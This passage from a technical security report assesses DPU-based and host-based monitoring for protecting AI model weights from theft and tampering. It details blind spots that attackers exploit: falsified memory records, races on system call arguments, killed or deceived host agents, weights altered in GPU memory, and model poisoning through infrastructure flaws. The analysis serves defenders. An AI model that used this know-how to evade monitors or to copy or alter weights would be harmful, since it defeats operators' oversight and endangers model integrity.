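IOValve reduced raw network throughput by 17% to 39% but slowed language-model work much less. Fine-tuning the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models took 2.1% to 4.1% longer. In batched inference with the 8-billion-parameter model, peak throughput fell by 1.4%, and reductions across all batch sizes ranged from 0.2% to 8.5%.

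These results probably understate the overhead on a modern cluster. The test used two servers, each with one NVIDIA P40, a GPU from 2016. A slow GPU spends longer calculating between messages, which hides network delays. Faster GPUs would wait for the network more often, and a cluster of thousands of hosts would have to send dummy messages between many more pairs of hosts.

In the hypothetical theft, IOValve would stop host B from sending anything to a rented cloud account, because the account isn't on the list of partners. But it wouldn't find the intruder, and it would make detection harder for monitors elsewhere on the network. IOValve keeps traffic volume constant, so a switch couldn't use a sudden rise as evidence, and the DPU would have to record how much of each stream was real data.

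Lee and colleagues acknowledge that IOValve is poorly suited to chatbots, whose messages vary in length and need quick replies. Padding every reply to the same large size would waste much of the network's capacity. IOValve is therefore best suited to training and batch processing, where hosts exchange data with a fixed set of partners in regular patterns.

### Cutting off a server

After a serious alert, the operator can isolate the host with a DPU rule that drops all of the host's packets. In Zero Trust mode, an intruder who controls the host's kernel can't remove the rule. The card's own management port keeps working, so the DPU can keep reading the host's memory and sending evidence to investigators.

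Isolation has to cover connections that are already open. Changing the policy for new connections may not stop a transfer whose packets match an existing rule on the fast path, so the software must remove that rule or put the block ahead of it. Isolation also has to cover the back-end network, or the intruder could continue through another host. Other links may bypass the DPU.

NVIDIA claims that Sentry can contain a threat within milliseconds. At 100 gigabits a second, a thief can send 125 megabytes in 10 milliseconds, a tiny fraction of a model's weights. If a person took five minutes to approve isolating the host, all the weights would already be gone. Fast automatic isolation is therefore most valuable where outgoing traffic has no limit, but isolating the wrong host can halt a training job that uses thousands of others.

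The operator can often choose a milder response. Blocking only the suspicious connection, or only traffic to the internet, would stop most thefts without interrupting the host's training traffic. With a limit of one gigabit per second in place, a security team would have more than two hours to decide before the full terabyte was copied out.

### File rules in DOCA Vault

Blocking the theft at step 6, when the attacker reads the weights from storage, would be better than catching the weights on their way out. NVIDIA designed DOCA Vault to control which programs can use which files. It works with DOCA SNAP, software that makes remote storage look like a local device to the host while sending requests to open files through the DPU.

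Suppose host B has a rule that only the approved inference server may read the weight files. When a program asks for one, the DPU holds the request while Vault gets the program's identity from Argus. Vault then checks the program, the file and the requested action (such as opening, reading or writing) against the rules. If the request comes from a copying tool the attacker has just started, Vault refuses it, and the refusal can serve as an alert. Ordinary file permissions are often based on user accounts, so under them the same tool might succeed with a stolen account.

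NVIDIA says Vault continues to enforce its rules when the host's operating system is compromised. Vault runs on a separate computer, but it relies on the host's memory to identify programs, and the host's kernel sends the file requests. An attacker who controls the kernel might alter the record of the copying tool or send a request on behalf of the approved inference server. Vault would then apply a rule meant for a different program. NVIDIA's post does not explain how Vault links a request to a process or how it would detect this deception.

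Identifying the process accurately isn't always enough either. An attacker who injects code into the inference server can read the weights under that server's identity. Malicious Python scripts could also get through, as they can with Argus's hash checks. If Vault used a process record from Argus's previous scan, it could also misidentify a process, because a different program might now be running under the same process ID.

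The attacker may not need to read the files, because Host B loaded the weights when it started and parts of them may still be in main memory. Someone who controls the kernel can copy them from there without sending a storage request. Vault is therefore most useful before the attacker gains that control. It could stop an intruder who is still confined to a container, or a legitimate user running an unapproved program.

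Vault covers only file-based storage. Many AI clusters also keep datasets and checkpoints in object storage, which programs reach through web requests instead of the file system. If host B's credential also works there, the attacker can download the weights without triggering Vault's file rules. The operator would need separate access rules on the object store, and would have to update both sets whenever someone moved or copied the weights.

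## What a monitor outside the host cannot see

Vault cannot stop an attacker from copying weights that are already in memory, and DPU-based monitoring has many gaps like this. The card may be unable to read the evidence, or it may read the evidence but be unable to tell that anything is wrong. A few of these gaps are permanent, but operators can close many of the others by changing settings or adding a second monitor elsewhere.

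### Memory that changes during a scan

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RDMI, like any monitor that reads memory from a separate device, has trouble with processor caches, changing data and registers.

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, small fast memories on the chip, and may not copy a change back to main memory for some time. Liu and colleagues therefore warn that a network card reading main memory may get an old version of a record. They expect to solve this with newer interconnects such as CXL (Compute Express Link), which keeps the copies held by processors and devices consistent.

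The warning is probably too pessimistic for most servers. On ordinary x86 machines and most Arm servers, the hardware checks the processors' caches when a device reads memory over PCI Express, unless the device asks it not to. A BlueField card should therefore normally get the current value without CXL. CXL could help in another way, because the hardware has to notify a device when a processor changes data that the device has cached. A monitor could use those notices to follow important records without rereading them, but only the few that fit in the card's cache.

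Data that changes while the card is reading it is a harder problem. RDMI takes 2.675 milliseconds to read the process list, and a three-gigahertz processor core runs about eight million clock cycles in that time. The kernel may remove the record that the card is about to read and reuse its memory, so the monitor loses its place in the list or reports invalid data. RDMI's slowest query takes 56 times as long, so the data is much more likely to change during the read.

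Pausing the machine would keep records from changing during a scan, and RealmEye suspends a virtual machine while it reads the memory. A DPU has no comparable way to pause a host that runs without a hypervisor, and stopping one host in a large training job would hold up all the others. Orenbach and colleagues report that BlueGuard's reads take microseconds, which gives the kernel less time to alter a record during a scan, but records can still change because the host keeps running. A second reading catches most of the resulting errors, though it can't reveal a process that started and ended between scans.

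Memory that should never change is much easier to check. NVIDIA's *DOCA App Shield Agent Application Guide* describes an agent that hashes only read-only pages. The hashes should be the same at any moment unless someone has tampered with the pages.

A network card cannot read the processor's registers, which are its own working storage, because DMA reaches only memory. On x86 processors, the CR3 register holds the address of the page tables in use. Liu and colleagues cite research in which an attacker made the processor use different page tables from the ones an outside monitor was reading, so the monitor would translate addresses wrongly. The kernel saves a process's registers to memory when it switches to another process, but a DPU that reads those gets old values. Neither CXL nor BlueGuard gives a card access to live registers, though a hypervisor and some processor firmware can read them.

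### Confidential virtual machines

Confidential virtual machines, such as those using AMD's SEV-SNP or Arm's CCA, have encrypted memory, and a DPU that tries to read it gets unusable bytes or an error. The DPU can still measure the virtual machine's network and storage traffic, but it can't list the processes running inside or check the programs against a baseline.

This gap is deliberate. Even an honest operator may have a dishonest employee or an intruder in its management network, and either would want the access that a memory-reading monitor has. The hardware can't distinguish a security scan from a theft, so an exception for the operator's monitor would defeat the purpose of the encryption.

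The operator also has a good case, because the encryption protects whatever is inside the virtual machine, including an intruder. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the design, describes protection against someone with full control of the hypervisor, but it excludes software bugs, side channels and invasive physical attacks from the guarantee. A flaw in the tenant's inference server is therefore as dangerous as it would be without encryption. An attacker who exploits it could use the machine to attack the operator's other customers, and the operator couldn't look inside to find the cause. Qu and colleagues point out that the tenant is also harmed, because the isolation it pays for can hide a rootkit that steals the model's weights.

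According to *SoK* (2025), a study of trust in confidential virtual machines, AMD's attestation report typically includes a hash of only the virtual firmware that starts the machine. Patches to the hypervisor and firmware allow a more complete measurement of the startup, but even a complete measurement would not reveal an intruder who arrived after startup.

The conflict is much easier to resolve if the monitor reports to the tenant. AMD lets a tenant divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels, with level 0 the most powerful. 00SEVen, an earlier research system that Qu and colleagues compare with their own, puts a monitor at level 0 and the operating system at a less powerful level. An intruder who takes over the operating system still can't read or change the monitor, which can check the process list and the system call table and send its findings to the tenant's own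 computer. *PS-UIE* (2026) uses the same kind of separation to check the integrity of programs. Such monitors run inside the virtual machine, so they aren't agentless, but like a DPU they don't depend on the kernel they monitor.

Arm's design has no such levels, so RealmEye runs in firmware instead. It encrypts its findings for the tenant, and the hypervisor only passes them on. It can also schedule its own scans, which prevents a malicious hypervisor from warning an intruder in advance. But running in firmware adds code to one of the most trusted parts of the system, and a bug in the monitor could expose every confidential virtual machine on the host. Qu and colleagues leave attacks on that firmware out of their analysis.

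Neither system helps an operator whose tenant is the attacker, because that tenant would not forward the alerts. The operator has to rely on monitoring traffic and GPU use, and on its power to cut the tenant off. A developer that owns its cluster has an easier choice, since it is both tenant and operator. It could run a monitor inside confidential virtual machines on inference hosts, where the weights need protection even from administrators, and use DPU scans on research hosts.

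### IOMMU settings

The IOMMU can block a DPU's reads on an ordinary host too, so Argus may need passthrough. NVIDIA's November 2025 guide tells administrators to turn passthrough on only if the card's reads fail and the host logs IOMMU errors. Waiting for those errors is safer because the guide's setting applies to every device that the host's kernel manages. With passthrough on, a compromised GPU or drive could read or write any part of the host's memory.

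Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes an attack of this kind. Rowhammer flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing nearby cells. Two research teams independently used it to flip bits in the memory of NVIDIA Ampere GPUs and, from there, gain full control of the host's memory. The attack required the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting. Leaving the IOMMU on in passthrough mode would probably offer little protection, because that mode also lets a GPU address physical memory directly.

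Liu and colleagues turned off the IOMMU to test RDMI. For real use, they suggest PCI Express's Address Translation Service, which lets a card mark its requests as already translated so that the IOMMU doesn't translate them again. The IOMMU could then still restrict other devices, and a compromised kernel couldn't use it to misdirect the card's reads. The operator would have to trust the card completely, as anyone who runs Argus already does.

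Linux can also apply passthrough to one group of devices instead of all of them. NVIDIA's guide gives only the general setting, so an operator would have to test whether Argus works with the narrower one. That test would be worth a day's work on a cluster that holds valuable weights.

### Approved programs with altered instructions

Suppose a training container uses an approved Python interpreter to run a script called `train.py`. Someone with permission to edit the script adds a line that saves a second copy of each checkpoint in another folder. The interpreter's hash still matches the baseline, the command line is the same and the GPUs are as busy as before. If they edited the script on the host, Argus may report the changed file, among many identical alerts for log files. If they edited it in the company's code repository, Argus doesn't report the change. It may list the extra checkpoint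 file when the script opens it, as one informational event among thousands.

Hashing the process's code in memory wouldn't reveal a change to the script either, because the read-only pages contain the interpreter, which is identical whatever script it runs. The script is data, stored in memory that the interpreter can write to.

A DPU could physically read a Python script in the host's memory, although NVIDIA limits Argus to kernel structures. A monitor that read scripts would need a map of Python's internal records for each version of Python, in addition to its map of the kernel. The operator would also have to accept a card that reads prompts and access tokens. Even then, the monitor could report only that the script differs from an approved copy. It couldn't distinguish a new line that steals data from one that makes a sensible backup, because the difference depends on what the engineer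 was supposed to be doing, which isn't recorded in the host's memory.

It is better to check the script before it runs. The operator can set the scheduler to start only code that a second engineer has reviewed and signed, at least for jobs that can read the weights. That would be a nuisance in a research cluster, where people change their scripts many times a day, but most research jobs don't need access to the company's best model.

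Valid credentials cause the same difficulty, as when the stolen token in the hypothetical theft belongs to an engineer who works with the weights. Login records and the storage system's logs are then better evidence than anything a DPU can collect. A rule that two people must approve any full copy of the weights would help even more.

A legitimate service can also carry out an attacker's request. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reports that researchers used a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, to reach Ollama, a program that runs models. They then used Ollama to make a lasting change to a model's behaviour. A list of approved hashes would probably not have helped, because Ollama itself made the change. The remedy was to fix the access controls, and NVIDIA has released a patch.

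A DPU-based monitor is even less able to detect poisoned training data. It might identify the process that wrote a dataset, but it examines processes and packets, so it can't distinguish examples that teach a model unwanted behavior from any others. Security software on the host has the same limit. To find poisoned data, a developer has to keep records of where the data came from, inspect it and test the trained model.

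### GPU memory

A running model's weights are mostly in GPU memory, which the scans described so far don't cover. Argus reports GPU metrics, but the amount of memory in use is the same whether or not the weights are correct.

*Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026) describes a laboratory attack run at Stealthium, a company that sells GPU security software. A malicious Python module used rank-one model editing to rewrite part of a model already in GPU memory, and the model then gave corrupted answers. Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that security tools built for CPUs miss this kind of attack. Their sensor runs on the host and traces each GPU operation back to the Python code that started it. They are still researching how to detect the changed weights themselves.

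A DPU might be able to check some of the contents of GPU memory. Network cards can already read GPU memory by DMA when the GPU's driver allows it, which is how GPUs in different servers exchange data quickly. Weights stay the same during inference, so a card could hash them and compare the result with a known value. Reading a terabyte at 32 gigabytes per second would take 31 seconds and compete with the host's other traffic.

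Checking a sample would be much faster. Suppose the card divides the terabyte into a million one-megabyte blocks and checks a random 1% of them, which takes 0.3 seconds. An edit that alters one 100-megabyte matrix changes about 100 blocks. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. After five independent samples, the chance is above 99%. For an edit confined to a single block, the chance of detection after five samples is only about 5%.

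No widely known DPU product does this, and there are practical obstacles. Serving software often splits or converts the weights as it loads them, so the operator would have to record the hashes after loading. Training changes the weights at every step, so there are no fixed values to compare. Some newer NVIDIA GPUs can also block other devices as part of confidential computing, so the card would again have no access.

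### The Eclypsium demonstration

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published research, done with NVIDIA, on how compromised infrastructure can change a model's answers. Its central point, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), is that an operator may verify a model's files before loading them, but a component with enough privileges can alter the loaded copy afterwards. Eclypsium calls the difference between the verified files and the running model an "integrity gap".

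*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) reports that researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second example, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says such an attack takes less than a minute, that users notice nothing and that other companies' hardware is also vulnerable. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports that the host is the easiest target, but that attackers can also get in through firmware, management processors and other devices. A small change could, for instance, lead a model to write insecure code.

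*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) reports that the compromise is invisible to traditional security controls. Eclypsium sells an alternative to those controls, but two independent hardware experts reportedly also endorsed the findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. If those protections include the IOMMU, that protection is weaker on hosts where Argus needs passthrough.

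A DPU's chance of detecting this kind of tampering depends on where the tampering starts. If the attacker runs an unapproved program on the host or loads a new kernel module, Argus may report it. Firmware or another device can make a change without creating a process that Argus could detect. An operator with many copies of the same inference server could send each one the same test questions and compare the answers, which would reveal broad damage regardless of its source. A change that affects answers on a single subject would probably go undetected unless one of the questions covered that subject.

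### Links and devices outside the card's reach

A DPU can't inspect traffic that takes another route or firmware that isn't in main memory.

| Part of the cluster | What the DPU misses | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links between GPUs | Data moving within a server or rack | Counters on the GPUs and their switches |
| Separate cards for the back-end network | RDMA transfers between hosts | Switch records; DPU control of those cards, as in BlueField Astra |
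| The host's BMC | Logins and commands on the management network | Monitoring on that network; BMC logs sent elsewhere |
| Firmware on the host and its devices | Changes stored in the devices' own chips | Attestation of the host; comparison with approved firmware |

The unmonitored links matter less for weight theft than it might appear from the table. An attacker can move weights between GPUs without sending a packet through the DPU, but still has to get the copy out of the cluster. If every exit limits outgoing traffic, the operator has another chance to stop the theft.

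The BMC is more worrying, because it can control the host. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA warns that a compromised BMC can give an intruder lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines. Eclypsium cites a flaw in AMI's widely used MegaRAC firmware that let attackers bypass the login remotely and received the maximum severity score of 10. Cloud companies reuse servers for different customers, so malicious firmware left by one customer could still be there for the next.

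A DPU can't find such firmware, because the BMC has its own memory and the host's processors reserve some main memory for firmware and prevent devices from reading it. The BlueField attestation described earlier covers the card's firmware but not the host's, so the operator needs to check the host and its BMC separately, preferably each time a server changes hands.

### Hosts and processes missing from the scan

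If Argus can't find or build a map of a host's kernel, it sends an error such as "No Matching Profile Found", and the host goes unmonitored until someone supplies the missing file. This is most likely on clusters whose operators build their own kernels, because those kernels have no public debugging package. Updating 500 hosts to a kernel that Argus can't map could leave them all unmonitored at once. NVIDIA classifies these errors as system activity, so a security team that collects only alerts wouldn't receive them.

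Argus has configurable limits on processes, threads, open files, memory regions and the length of text. On a host with 2,600 processes and a limit of 2,000, Argus would leave 600 unexamined. These could well be the newest, because Linux adds each new process to the end of its list, and a monitor that reads the list in order would reach the limit before it got to them. An operator should set the limits well above the busiest job's needs and treat any message that Argus has reached a limit as a fault to fix that day.

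The network alerts in Argus cover only TCP connections, though their names might suggest a wider scope. RDMA over Ethernet and some web traffic use UDP instead. An operator can use DOCA Flow on the same card to count the UDP packets that pass through the card, but the count doesn't identify the program that sent them.

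## Monitoring from outside compared with agents on the host

A host agent can identify the program behind those UDP packets, because the kernel supplies the information while the program is running. It can also report many actions as they happen and stop some of them, whereas a DPU has to wait for its next reading. But an intruder who controls the kernel can disable a host agent or feed it false information. The agent also uses the host's processors, and a bug in it can crash the host.

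### How a modern host agent works

Host agents used to rely on kernel modules, where one bug could crash the machine. On Linux, many now use eBPF, which lets them run small programs inside the kernel. The kernel first checks each program and rejects any that might never finish or might access memory outside its limits. These programs collect events inside the kernel. An ordinary program on the host loads them, receives their reports and sends alerts to the security team.

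Each eBPF program attaches to a hook, a point in the kernel's code that triggers the program. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) distinguishes hooks that can block an action from hooks that can only observe it. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks run before a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, and can block it. Tracepoints and kprobes, which are also common hooks, can only observe. Falco, a popular open-source host agent, only raises alerts, while Tetragon can also block actions.

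Galletta's own system, BPFENCE, can also track a program's earlier actions. One of its rules covers a program that reads a private login key, connects to another machine and then tries to run a command. Many legitimate programs do one of these things, so BPFENCE waits for the third step before killing the program. It correctly handled imitations of seven attack patterns and did not interfere with a harmless lookalike of each, but seven pairs are too few to estimate how well it would work on a busy cluster.

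Periodic reading from outside would probably miss most of that sequence. Suppose a program takes 50 milliseconds to steal a credential and a DPU reads the process list once a second. The chance that a reading falls within those 50 milliseconds is 5%, and even that reading might not show which file the program opened. A host agent with a hook on file access would record the event every time, if it kept up with the load. *eBPF-PATROL* (2025) reports an average of 23 microseconds between intercepting a system call (a program's request to the kernel) and deciding whether to allow it. But the DPU's average delay of half a second makes no practical difference for a reverse shell that stays open for 22 hours.

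Host agents can also record false information or lose events. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, describe a race in which an attacker's program asks the kernel to open a file, the host agent records the file's name, and the program then changes the name in its own memory before the kernel uses it. They found that 69% of Linux system calls take at least one argument that is vulnerable to this race. LSM hooks resist it because they run after the kernel has copied the argument into its own memory.

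The same researchers tested four research tools that link events into a graph of causes and effects. In most tests, these tools lost 90% to 100% of events. A fifth tool, which wrote simpler records, lost none. Widely used monitoring tools also lost many events when they recorded many types of system calls. An operator should test a host agent under the cluster's heaviest load before assuming that it reports everything.

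### Intruders with administrator rights

Anyone with administrator rights can normally stop a host agent's user-space program and remove its eBPF programs. InfoQ's *ebpf for security observability* describes an intruder who escaped from a container undetected after killing the helper container that collected logs. Commercial host agents often resist removal, but their defences depend on the kernel. Galletta's guarantees for BPFENCE likewise assume that the attacker can't compromise the kernel.

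Stopping a host agent is noticeable because its central server stops receiving messages. An intruder who controls the kernel can instead leave the agent running and hide selected events from it, which is harder to notice. A DPU in Zero Trust mode keeps working in either case, although the intruder can still try to falsify the memory it reads.

### Processor cost and lost training time

Vendors often argue that host agents use too much of an AI server's computing resources. SecurityWeek's *Enhancing Data Center Security Without Sacrificing Performance*, an opinion piece, claims that some operators are quietly disabling security on their most critical compute nodes, but it names no operators and gives no measurements.

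The best figures from GPU servers come from tools that use eBPF to diagnose slow jobs, not to find intruders. *SysOM-AI* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Alibaba runs on more than 80,000 GPUs. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (Darzi, Pareja and Bharadwaj, 2025) reports tests of a similar tool on a single server. The table also includes a 2025 study of Falco and Tetragon by Her and colleagues, as Galletta reports it.

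| Tool and source | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's profiler (Zheng and colleagues) | Training a small language model on two A100 GPUs | 0.33% lower throughput by default; 1.72% at full sampling |
| Diagnostic tool (Darzi and colleagues) | Communication between four A100 GPUs | 1.21% of CPU capacity |
| BPFENCE (Galletta) | Nginx web server on a laptop | 5.5% fewer requests |
| Tetragon and Falco (Her and colleagues) | Small benchmark without GPUs | 9.79% and 9.96% |
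| One LSM hook (Houssel and colleagues) | Network connections; new processes; new files | 0.89%; 1.13%; 7.27% more CPU time |
| Host agent that blocks actions (*eBPF-PATROL*) | Processor-heavy and storage-heavy programs | Under 2.5% on average |

The overhead depends heavily on how often the hooks run. BPFENCE added 240 nanoseconds to a pair of system calls that opened and closed a file, which normally took 1,318 nanoseconds. For a program outside the rule's scope, it added 61 nanoseconds. Training does most of its work on the GPUs and makes relatively few system calls, so a security tool might slow it less than it would a web server, though loading millions of small files could change that. A test of Falco or Tetragon on a large training job would be much better evidence than any figure in the table, but no such test is widely known.

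Even small delays waste a lot of GPU time in training, because every GPU has to wait for the slowest one. Zheng and colleagues calculate that delaying one process by 0.3 milliseconds in every 100-millisecond step wastes over 70 GPU-hours a day in a 1,000-GPU job. A host agent that slowed such a job by 0.33% would waste 79 GPU-hours a day, or about $240 to $320 at the A100 rental price given earlier. A 1.72% slowdown would waste 413 GPU-hours a day. The 0.33% figure is no larger than the variation Zheng and colleagues measured with sampling turned off, so the actual slowdown from their default setting could be close to zero.

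Occasional bad interactions between host software and training jobs may matter more than average overhead. At Alibaba, an unrelated system service caused programs to compete for a kernel lock, and training steps on some hosts took 60% longer. In another job, more detailed logging cut throughput by 10%. Neither problem came from a security product, but a host agent that writes detailed logs could cause the second one.

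A DPU avoids most of this processor work, but its memory reads may still slow the host, as RDMI's did by up to 5.6%. On current evidence, a well-configured host agent may slow a training job little more than a DPU does. Resistance to tampering is therefore a much better reason to buy a DPU than lower overhead.

Host tools can also collect information about GPUs that a DPU can't easily get. *gpu_ext* (2025) runs eBPF programs on the GPU itself. Its monitoring tools slowed part of a language-model workload by 3% to 14%, compared with 85% to 87% for NVBit, an older tool. Even a constant 3% slowdown is a lot on a large cluster, so this kind of monitoring is better suited to an investigation or a sample of hosts.

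### When the monitor itself fails

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers running its host agent, Falcon. The file required 21 input values, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. Falcon's code in the Windows kernel tried to read the missing value, which crashed the computers.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again at each restart, before they could download a correction, so administrators had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed appointments. The file contained only data for recognising attacks, and CrowdStrike had sent it to customers without first trying it on a small group of them. The company has since introduced staged releases for such files.

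The faulty file didn't affect Linux, which most AI clusters run. eBPF's checker should prevent many similar crashes, but not all, because the checker and the kernel have bugs too. A host agent can also cause an outage without crashing anything, by blocking a program that the business needs. InfoQ therefore recommends observing first, adding alerts next and turning on blocking last.

Monitoring code that runs inside a training program can stop the job directly. According to *NCCLbpf* (2026), memory errors and deadlocks in NCCL's own inspection add-on crashed production training jobs. NCCL is NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs.

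A faulty DPU update would probably leave the host's kernel running but could still stop the cluster. If only Argus failed, the host should lose only its monitor, although Argus has enough rights on the card to do more damage. A fault in the card's networking software would be much worse, because the card blocks the host's traffic at startup until its rules are in place. A card that kept restarting would therefore keep its host off the network. If the card also provides the host's storage, as NVIDIA describes for DOCA SNAP, the host could lose access to its drives too.

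A bad update sent to every card at once could therefore halt all the jobs in a cluster. If a job on 1,000 hosts with eight GPUs each saves its progress every hour, a sudden stop loses half an hour of work on average, or 4,000 GPU-hours, in addition to the time the repair takes. Repair should be easier than it was in July 2024, because administrators can reinstall a card remotely through its BMC. If the update also broke the BMC, someone might have to visit every server.

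Operators should try each update on a few hosts first, preferably idle ones. A large training job usually stops if one of its hosts fails, so testing an update on 1% of the job's hosts could stop the whole job.

### NVIDIA's "1,000x" claim and disk snapshots

When NVIDIA announced Argus on April 28, 2025, it promised detection "up to 1,000x faster than existing agentless solutions", a figure SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated that day. In 2026, NVIDIA changed the comparison to "software-only agentless approaches". Neither NVIDIA announcement names the other products, the attack or the scan interval, and NVIDIA does not appear to have published a test that supports the number. The nearest published measurement is for a different system, BlueGuard, for which Orenbach and colleagues reported a 4.3-fold improvement over earlier work.

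Without the details, the claim could be modest or remarkable. In cloud security, "agentless" often refers to products that scan copies of disks, commonly once a day. A monitor that scanned every 86 seconds would be about 1,000 times as fast as that. To be 1,000 times as fast as a memory scanner that runs once a second, Argus would have to scan every millisecond. The claim does not compare Argus with host agents. If Argus scanned once a second, its average delay would be half a second, more than 20,000 times the 23 microseconds that *eBPF-PATROL* reports.

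A snapshot scanner works differently from Argus, although vendors call both agentless. The cloud's storage system copies a virtual machine's disk, and the scanner, running on another machine, checks the copy for known malware, outdated software and exposed passwords. This uses almost none of the running machine's resources and needs no special network card. But the copy doesn't contain running processes or open connections, so the scanner misses malware that exists only in memory. It also misses files that an intruder creates and deletes between two snapshots, a weakness that Houssel and colleagues point out in a research tool that compares file-system snapshots.

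Snapshots are most useful before an intrusion. In the example theft, a scan of host A's disk might have found the stored credential for host B, and the operator could have removed it before the attacker arrived. The scan might also have found the outdated container software that let the attacker escape the container. But cloud snapshots usually don't include drives built into the server, where GPU servers often keep working data.

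### Monitoring from a neighbouring virtual machine

If the host has a hypervisor, the operator can run the monitor in a separate virtual machine on the same host. Teguia, Duval and colleagues built such a system, GOODKIT (*Inside Out*, 2026). Its monitor, which they call an observer, runs beside the target virtual machine and has direct access to parts of the target's memory. An intruder who takes over the target's kernel can't stop the observer without also escaping from the virtual machine.

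GOODKIT also avoids a problem DPUs have with data that changes while they read it. Linux protects many shared records with locks so that two programs can't change them at the same time. The observer takes the same lock before it reads a list, as a program in the target's kernel would, and changes to that list wait until it has finished. LibVMI, the older library, normally pauses the whole virtual machine to get a consistent view.

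Across 14 ordinary programs, including Nginx and a database, one GOODKIT observer slowed the target by a factor of at most 1.06, while LibVMI slowed it by factors of 5.15 to 37.6. LibVMI slows the target more as it scans more often, which probably explains why Liu and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown. Teguia and colleagues also repeated the RDMI team's test with a rootkit that changes kernel data and quickly restores it. GOODKIT caught about 99% of the changes at rates of up to 500 a second, while LibVMI caught 0.16% at 200 a second.

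With four observers, GOODKIT's average slowdown rose to about 1.16 times, which would be hard to accept on a training cluster. Each observer also needs its own share of the host's processors and memory. None of the 14 programs tested was a GPU training job, so the slowdown for GPU training could be quite different.

The locks can also freeze the target. This happened when two or more observers read the target's thread list continuously, because the target could never get the lock it needed to update the list. Having one observer do the reading for all of them solved this. An observer that crashes while holding a lock could still stall the target, and Teguia and colleagues leave automatic recovery to future work. GOODKIT also does not yet handle records that Linux protects with RCU, a widely used method that lets programs read without taking a lock.

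GOODKIT changes the program that manages each virtual machine but not the hypervisor in the host's kernel, which makes it easier for a cloud company to adopt. The operator still has to trust both. GOODKIT can't monitor containers that run directly on the hardware, so a DPU would be the better choice for those.

### Comparing the methods

The table compares typical versions of each method. The DPU's performance figures come from RDMI, which reads memory in much the same way.

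| | Host agent | DPU | Neighbouring virtual machine | Disk snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Actions as they happen and the program responsible | Kernel records at each reading; traffic through the card | Kernel records at each reading; disk requests | Files on the copied disk |
| Typical delay | Microseconds | Half the scan interval | Half the scan interval | Hours |
| Ability to block | Programs, files and connections | Traffic; file requests with Vault | Can restart the virtual machine | None |
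| Measured slowdown | 0.33% to 1.72% in training; 5.5% for Nginx | 0.1% to 5.6% for Redis and Nginx | Up to 1.06-fold with one observer | Almost none |
| Intruder with administrator rights | Can stop or deceive it | Can't stop it in Zero Trust mode; may falsify memory | Can't stop it from inside the target; may falsify memory | Can delete files before the copy |
| Its own faults | Can crash the host or block useful programs | Can cut off network and storage | Can freeze the target | Rarely affect the host |
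| Upkeep | Updates on every host | Kernel maps, card software and separate passwords | The same kernel as the target; modified virtual-machine software | Access rights to the disks |
| Privacy | Can read almost anything on the host | Can read all of main memory | Reads the memory regions that its settings allow | Can read every unencrypted file |

Operators who avoid a host agent still have to update software. NVIDIA released new versions of Argus in January and July 2026, and each may need testing with the card's firmware and the host's kernel. Host agents also have compatibility problems. LSM hooks for eBPF need Linux 5.7 or later, and attaching them to a single container needs 6.0.

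On privacy, the main difference is who controls the monitor. A tenant who rents a whole server can choose a host agent, limit what it collects and remove it. The cloud operator controls the DPU, so even if Argus reads only what NVIDIA says it does, the tenant has to trust the operator to run nothing else there. A commercial host agent may send its records to its vendor's cloud, so a tenant who uses one still has to check where the data goes.

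### Combining them in the invented theft

A host agent and a DPU complement each other because an attacker has to defeat each in a different way. Security teams can also combine records from both in one database, which NVIDIA encourages.

When the attacker opens a shell on host A, the host agent can report it at once. If data-preparation jobs never need a shell, an LSM hook could block it. But if the operator allows shells for debugging, the attacker could escape from the container, take control of the kernel and stop the host agent. At its next reading, the DPU would find the agent's process missing, which is strong evidence of an intrusion unless someone has planned maintenance. The 14 alerts in NVIDIA's guide do not include one for a missing process, so the security team would have to write this rule itself.

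A more careful attacker leaves the host agent running and hides the shell from it. The security team can compare the host agent's list of processes with the list the DPU reads from memory. A process that appears in two successive DPU readings but never in the host agent's records deserves immediate investigation.

Once the attacker controls the kernel, neither monitor is likely to catch them stealing the credential. After a serious alert on host A, the operator should therefore assume that the attacker has every credential stored there, and revoke them all. If the operator does this within a few minutes, the stolen credential may no longer work on host B.

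If the attacker gets to host B first, the agent on host B is still reliable. It can report the unusual login and block an unfamiliar program from opening the weight files. If the attacker also takes over host B's kernel, the DPU can still limit outgoing traffic, so the security team has hours to respond instead of minutes.

Using both methods means paying for two products, investigating two sets of alerts and accepting the risk of faults in either. It also puts an agent on the host, so operators who want nothing extra there lose the main benefit of agentless monitoring. Using both is most justified on inference hosts and other machines that hold complete weights. On large training jobs, an operator could start with the DPU and a host agent that uses only a few hooks, such as those for new programs and kernel modules, then measure the effect on training speed before adding more hooks.

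## Measuring false alarms

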